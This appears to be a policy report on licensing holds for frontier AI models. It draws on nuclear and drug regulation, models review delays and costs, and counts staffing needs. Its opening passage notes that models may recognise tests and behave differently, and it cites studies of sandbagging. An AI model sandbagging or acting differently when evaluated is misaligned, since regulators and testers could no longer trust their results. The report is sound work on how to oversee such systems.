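Engineers can calculate how heat and pressure in a reactor will change as its power rises, so they can learn a good deal about operation at 50% power from a test at 25%. Developers have no similar way to calculate from a preview among trusted companies what will happen when millions of strangers use a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Reactors can also surprise their operators, but when faulty turbine logic did so at Vogtle, the operators could trace the cause and correct it. Unlike a reactor,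 a model might also recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

Nuclear regulators approve a largely fixed design. Southern Nuclear changed the Vogtle design many times, but engineers could describe each change and review its effects. Another round of training alters billions of numbers in a model at once, and nobody can read those numbers to find out what changed. Developers can test the new version, but those tests have weaknesses. A thief can also copy a model's weights and run them anywhere, which isn't possible with a reactor.

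In some ways, AI models are easier to test and shut down than nuclear reactors. Testers can have a model attack a simulated network thousands of times, whereas nobody would deliberately melt down a reactor as a test. They can also test the exact version that the public will use. A developer can switch off a hosted model within minutes, while a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down.

A regulator could therefore copy the nuclear procedure but not expect the same confidence in the result. *Certified Safe* lists the design of reliable experiments among the main obstacles to approving AI models, and the studies of sandbagging and test recognition suggest that this is still true. A regulator granting consent today could honestly say only that competent people had looked hard for serious problems, found none they could not manage, and could stop the model if they were wrong. That may be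 enough to justify consent for a hosted model.

### Steps that cannot be undone, and changes that reopen a consent

A developer cannot withdraw a model once someone has published or stolen its weights. The developer also cannot take back attack instructions the model has given a user, or recover what competitors have learned by training their own models on its answers. Damage inside the company is sometimes reversible. Staff can delete a successor that a faulty model helped to train, but only if they discover the fault and nobody has copied the successor. Steps that may cause irreversible harm need the strongest evidence. A regulator could accept weaker evidence for a small hosted preview if it had the power to end the preview.

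Consent also has to keep up with changes to the model. A changelog entry in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), dated two days after launch, records that the company had revised some of the safeguards. If every change needed consent, developers would have to wait before making urgent repairs. It would work better to classify changes by their importance to safety, as the British rule for reactors under construction does.

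| Change | What the regulator should require |
|---|---|
| The developer tightens a filter or fixes a fault. | Notice, with test results afterwards |
| The developer loosens a safeguard. | Consent, after attacks on the new version |
| The developer trains the model further. | New capability evaluations, and consent if a score rises by more than an agreed margin |
| The model gets new tools or wider permissions. | Consent if it can now reach sensitive systems or work much longer without supervision |
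| A new group of users gets access, or use grows beyond an agreed multiple of the earlier record. | Consent based on the new users and the larger scale |
| Someone finds a serious jailbreak or a way to get much more out of the model. | A prompt review, even though the developer has changed nothing |

Some important changes do not alter a model's weights. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the verification programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos. A rule that applied only to new models or further training would not cover such changes.

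The developer would normally classify its own changes, since it makes so many, and inspectors would check a sample. A consent should also reopen if one of the facts behind it turns out to be false. Anthropic might have had no change to report when its filters were not running on its contractors' chats, because the protection had been missing from the start.

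## How long the holds would last and what they would cost

A regulator needs time to check the evidence for a consent, but the developer may still be repairing the new model's safeguards and preparing to serve customers during the review. If the review ends before that work does, the hold does not delay deployment.

### How long the waits were

| Case | Wait for a decision | Work that would have gone ahead anyway |
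|---|---|---|
| Hinkley Point C, first concrete | 81 days | Little, because NNB was ready to start when it asked |
| Hinkley Point C, pumping station | 57 days | Construction elsewhere on the site |
| Hinkley Point C, raft | Less than a week | Much of NNB's own review, which took most of a year |
| Vogtle, fuel loading at units 3 and 4 | 5 and 8 days | Many of the tests of the preceding decade |
| Claude Mythos Preview, internal use | 1 day | None, because the company stopped in order to do the review |
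| OpenAI, pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | Some of the security repairs |
| Fable 5, withdrawal | 18 days | None, because the model was already in use |
| GPT-5.6, wider release | 13 days | Some repairs to safeguards |

The shortest nuclear waits followed early review of the evidence. The AI holds all ended within three weeks, but none required a full safety case to be assessed, so they are a poor guide to how long a proper review would take.

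### A simple model of the delay

The delay at a hold depends on four quantities. *R* is the regulator's review time, and *W* is the work the developer still has to do for its own reasons when the review starts. *p* is the chance that the developer fails the review, and *F* is the time it then needs to fix the problem and resubmit. The expected delay *D* is

*D* = max(0, *R* − *W*) + *p* × *F*

The first term is how long the review continues after the developer finishes its own work. It cannot be negative, because a quick review does not help the developer finish sooner.

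The table applies the formula to two invented regimes: a light one, in which the regulator mostly checks the developer's own tests, and a heavy one, in which it reads a full safety case and does many of the tests itself. All the inputs are assumptions, although a few are close to real figures. The heavy training review takes ONR's usual three months, the heavy release review takes about as long as the pumping station did, and the single day of work left before internal use matches Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview.

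| Hold and regime | Review (days) | Own work left (days) | Chance of failure | Fix and resubmit (days) | Added delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scale-up, light | 14 | 14 | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Internal use, light | 3 | 1 | 20% | 10 | 4 |
| External release, light | 14 | 21 | 20% | 15 | 3 |
| Expanded access, light | 7 | 5 | 10% | 10 | 3 |
| **All four, light** | | | | | **12** |
| Training scale-up, heavy | 90 | 14 | 20% | 40 | 84 |
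| Internal use, heavy | 30 | 1 | 40% | 30 | 41 |
| External release, heavy | 60 | 21 | 40% | 40 | 55 |
| Expanded access, heavy | 30 | 5 | 20% | 20 | 29 |
| **All four, heavy** | | | | | **209** |

Reviews that outlast the developer's own work account for 169 of the 209 days under the heavy regime, while failures account for 8 of the 12 days under the light regime. A slow regulator would therefore save developers the most time by starting reviews earlier or hiring more people, and a quick regulator would do so by making it clearer what counts as a pass.

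These are averages, so individual waits differ. At the heavy release hold, a developer that passes the first time waits 39 days and one that fails once waits 79. The formula assumes nobody fails twice. If every resubmission had the same 40% chance of failing, the expected number of failures would rise from 0.4 to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the average delay would rise from 55 days to about 66.

A release hold need not slow a company's development of new models. The company can prepare a model's successor while that model waits for release, so each release is delayed by about the same amount and the interval between releases stays the same. Delays to training and internal use are more likely to accumulate, because researchers use each model to help build the next.

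### The regulator's workload

The average number of models under review equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, counted four Google DeepMind model releases in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. If each review took 30 days, the company would have had about 2.4 models under review on an average day (4/49 × 30). Five companies releasing at the same pace would have about 12 in total.

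If each review needs six technical staff, twelve reviews at once would need a little over 70 people. IFP, a technology policy think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, so the reviewers would cost about $26 million a year, not including computing power.

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, $10 million from Congress and the rest from a loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that Britain's AISI had more than three times as many staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put AISI at roughly 100 employees in May, which would mean CAISI had perhaps 30. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

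CAISI is also politically weak. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and now reports informally to a White House office. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The June executive order gave it no role, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted, but CAISI later tested GPT-5.6.

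Even AISI might struggle to keep up with compulsory reviews. It tested more than 30 frontier models in the roughly two years to the end of 2025. Google DeepMind alone would release about 30 in one year if it kept up its autumn pace.

A regulator with just enough staff for the average workload would still build up a queue, because developers do not space out their submissions evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, one team handles submissions that arrive at random and take a random length of time to review. The average time from submission to decision is then the average review time divided by the fraction of the time that the team is free. If reviews take ten days on average, a team that is busy 80% of the time will take an average of 50 days to answer, and one that is busy 90% of the time will take 100. Several teams sharing the work would answer sooner, but a fast regulator would still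 have to pay for staff who are sometimes idle.

A regulator may also stop work because of its own mistakes. Eastern Eye reported that AISI suspended further tests of Mythos 5 and reviewed its procedures after its testers gave the model too much internet access. If Mythos 5 had needed AISI's consent, Anthropic would have had to wait while AISI fixed its controls.

### How fast testers have worked

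Outside testers have usually had a week or two with a model before release. According to a list in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. CAISI had about a week with each, and METR spent three weeks on GPT-5. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations of systemic risk.

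Testers sometimes get no time with a model before its release. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it.

Two tests of Chinese models suggest what a longer review adds. CAISI (2026) finished a full assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, 22 days after its release. The assessment covered the model's general and cyber abilities, safeguards and resistance to attacks. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, British and American testers published preliminary results within a week, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber abilities. Its overall estimate comes from a single set of 41 tasks and so has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

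In the shorter test, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The results came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, so a regulator with power over Moonshot could still have acted on them.

Money also limits testing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A regulator that met its deadlines by cutting the computing budget for each test could consent to models that would have failed a better test.

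### What a day of waiting costs

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $185 million a day. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, or about $137 million a day.

A hold on a new model would cost much less than that, because customers would keep paying for existing models. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, each day of delay would postpone about $18.5 million in sales. Twelve days under the light regime would cost $222 million, and 209 days under the heavy one about $3.9 billion.

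The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure varies widely between models. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months, largely because its newest model, GPT-6.2, had a disappointing debut. Holding back that model might have cost OpenAI almost nothing in sales. Lost revenue also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and it doesn't subtract the costs a company avoids while it isn't serving the model.

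The developer would also lose some of its lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If American developers had to wait 209 days and Chinese ones did not, people could download a comparable Chinese model months before they could use the American one, and from then on the hold would not protect anyone from those abilities.

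Twelve days would use up about an eighth of the 93-day lead. Rivals subject to the same rule would lose as much time, so their relative positions would change little.

Capabilities also keep growing while a model is on hold. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, the longest tasks models could complete would grow by about 6% in 12 days and to about 2.8 times their length in 209 days. Users, including those defending computer networks, would always be working with a model well behind what the laboratories already had.

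### What the wait could prevent

A hold is worthwhile if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs. On the same assumption about sales, delaying one Anthropic model by 30 days would cost about $555 million. To break even, the hold would have to cut the probability of an incident causing $10 billion in damage by about 5.6 percentage points, or that of a $100 billion disaster by just over half a percentage point. For a $1 billion incident, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, the cut would have to be about 56 percentage points, which no review could guarantee. The case for long holds therefore depends on very large disasters, whose probability is hardest to estimate.

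Holding back a model prevents little if people can already get its abilities elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument in defence of Fable 5, and CyberScoop reported that Chinese open models could do the same work. A regulator should check whether the abilities are available elsewhere at the start of a review, because the answer may make the rest of the review unnecessary.

Time is especially useful with cyber abilities because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards.

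A hold can lengthen or shorten that time. Suppose an open model will match a new closed model in 120 days. If trusted partners can use the closed model from the first day, they get the full 120 days to patch their systems, and attackers have no chance to defeat the public version's safeguards while the hold lasts. If the hold keeps the partners out for 30 days as well, they lose a quarter of their time. (The open model might also arrive a little later, if its developer learns from the closed model's answers.)

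Choosing the right partners may therefore matter more than the length of the hold. According to IFP, the federal agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic gave it to selected companies. Small hospitals and town water suppliers are even less likely to be chosen as partners, and they usually take longer to install a patch.

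### Two kinds of error in drug approval

Drug regulators have approved some products too early and others too late. The best-known case of delay preventing harm is that of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960, when the FDA had only 60 days to object. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia connected the drug with the birth defects, and the company withdrew its application.

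Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve thalidomide. The delay worked partly because people in other countries were already taking the drug, and the defects showed up there. If every country held back a new AI model at once, regulators would learn nothing just by waiting, so they would need tests or a limited preview.

Delay can also do harm. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory vetting of AI models but concedes that the FDA can take years or even decades to act. Sexton's example is a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia had started using it.

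The best evidence on both errors comes from a 1992 American law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees. The agency used the fees to hire more reviewers, and in return it accepted target dates for its decisions. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, a 2008 study by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

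A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues found that approvals clustered just before the target dates, and that drugs approved then went on to have more safety problems than drugs the FDA had approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the finding. If it is right, the extra reviewers probably did more good than the deadlines, and a deadline without extra reviewers could be dangerous.

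The drug figures probably overstate what AI users lose by waiting. A patient with an untreatable disease may die before a drug arrives, but most people waiting for a new AI model can use the previous one. The figures also understate the worst case for AI. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas a released model could harm people who never used it, and nobody can recall its weights once they are published.

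Both kinds of regulator have a reason to be too slow. Victims of a bad approval can be identified and will blame the official who gave it, while people who would have benefited from a faster decision often never find out that the delay hurt them. In AI, large companies would complain loudly about every late decision, which might correct or even reverse this bias.

### Ways to shorten a hold

The delay model roughly estimates how much time each remedy could save. The table starts from the heavy release hold, which adds 55 days. The new inputs are assumptions too.

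| Change | New assumption | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55 days |
| Rolling review | The review starts 39 days earlier. | 16 days |
| Criteria agreed in advance | The chance of failure falls from 40% to 20%. | 47 days |
| Rechecking only what failed | Fixing and resubmitting takes 15 days instead of 40. | 45 days |
| All three | | 3 days |
| A fixed clock of 30 days, without the other changes | The chance of failure rises to 60%, because officials refuse when they are unsure. | 33 days |

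In a rolling review, the regulator studies each part of the evidence as the developer finishes it, much as the NRC did with Southern Nuclear's closure notices. Of the three changes, this one saves the most time here. Together they reduce the delay to that of the light regime, while the regulator still does a 60-day review. But the developer has to submit a version of the model close to the final one. If the developer changes the model substantially near the end, the regulator must repeat some of the work and, short of time, may be tempted not to.

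A rolling review would help much less with internal use, because the regulator can't examine a model until training has produced it. The regulator could inspect the containment and the monitoring beforehand, leaving only the tests of the model itself for after training. It could also allow supervised use by a few staff during the wait.

With agreed criteria, developers are not failed for misunderstanding what the regulator wanted. The slow licence amendments at Vogtle are a reason to keep the criteria few and easy to change.

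Exempting small changes reduces the number of reviews rather than the length of each. If two of Google DeepMind's four autumn models had been minor variants that required only notice to the regulator, the company's average number of models under review would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.2. The shorter queue would benefit every other developer. The regulator would have to spend some of the time it saved on checking how developers had classified their changes.

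A fixed deadline for the regulator's decision gives developers a date they can plan around. But as the table suggests, it may only turn slow approvals into quick refusals, or into careless approvals if applications are approved by default when time runs out. The NRC's targets did speed up its reviews of amendments after 2017. For AI, a deadline would be safest if the regulator first hired the staff to meet it, and then reported publicly how often it failed to.

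More staff would be cheap compared with the delay. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, which is less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue. On the earlier assumption about sales, saving Anthropic five days of waiting would be worth more than $84 million. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to give CAISI $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Congress could at least get a first estimate of that need by multiplying expected submissions by review time.

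Congress could also use capacity outside CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's evaluation standards. The paper acknowledges that another assessor would add time, but these centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for funding. If they also ran some of the tests, CAISI could handle busy months with fewer reserve staff.

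### Which holds cost most, and who pays

If the regulator is quick, the hold on internal use would cause the most delay, because the developer has so little other work to do during it. After OpenAI restricted Astra, its researchers moved most of the affected reinforcement learning to other models, so they had a net loss of about 9% of the computing power for such work. At that rate, a developer would lose the equivalent of fewer than four days of such work over the heavy regime's 41 days. The true loss would be larger, because experiments on an older model are often less useful.

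With a slow regulator, the training hold would be the longest, at 84 days. The developer would not lose current sales and could use its chips for smaller experiments or serving customers. But the delay would push back every later step, and the developer would have to plan its largest runs around the regulator's calendar. The long review is also hard to justify on safety grounds, since the regulator could inspect security and the plans for stopping a run while the developer was still building the data centre.

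Holds on release and expanded access would put more of the burden on people outside the developer. Customers would wait for better tools, and security teams outside the preview would wait for help in finding flaws in their own systems. Small software companies that build products on someone else's model would also have to wait, with no say in how quickly the developer answered the regulator's questions.

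A delay of the same length would hurt small developers of frontier models most. Suppose a start-up has $60 million in the bank, spends $5 million a month and will have no income until it releases its first model. The heavy release hold would cost it about $9 million, or 15% of its cash. It would also need to hire people to write a safety case, an expense that a large company could spread over many models.

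Thresholds based on computing power or revenue exempt most small companies, but exempting one that had trained a very capable model cheaply would defeat the purpose of the hold. It would be better to keep the same safety standard and reduce the cost of meeting it. The regulator could run the tests itself for small developers and pay for them from fees that rise with revenue. Nuclear operators already pay most of the costs of ONR and NRC. Small developers would also need to see the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left them and open-source companies out when it previewed its framework.
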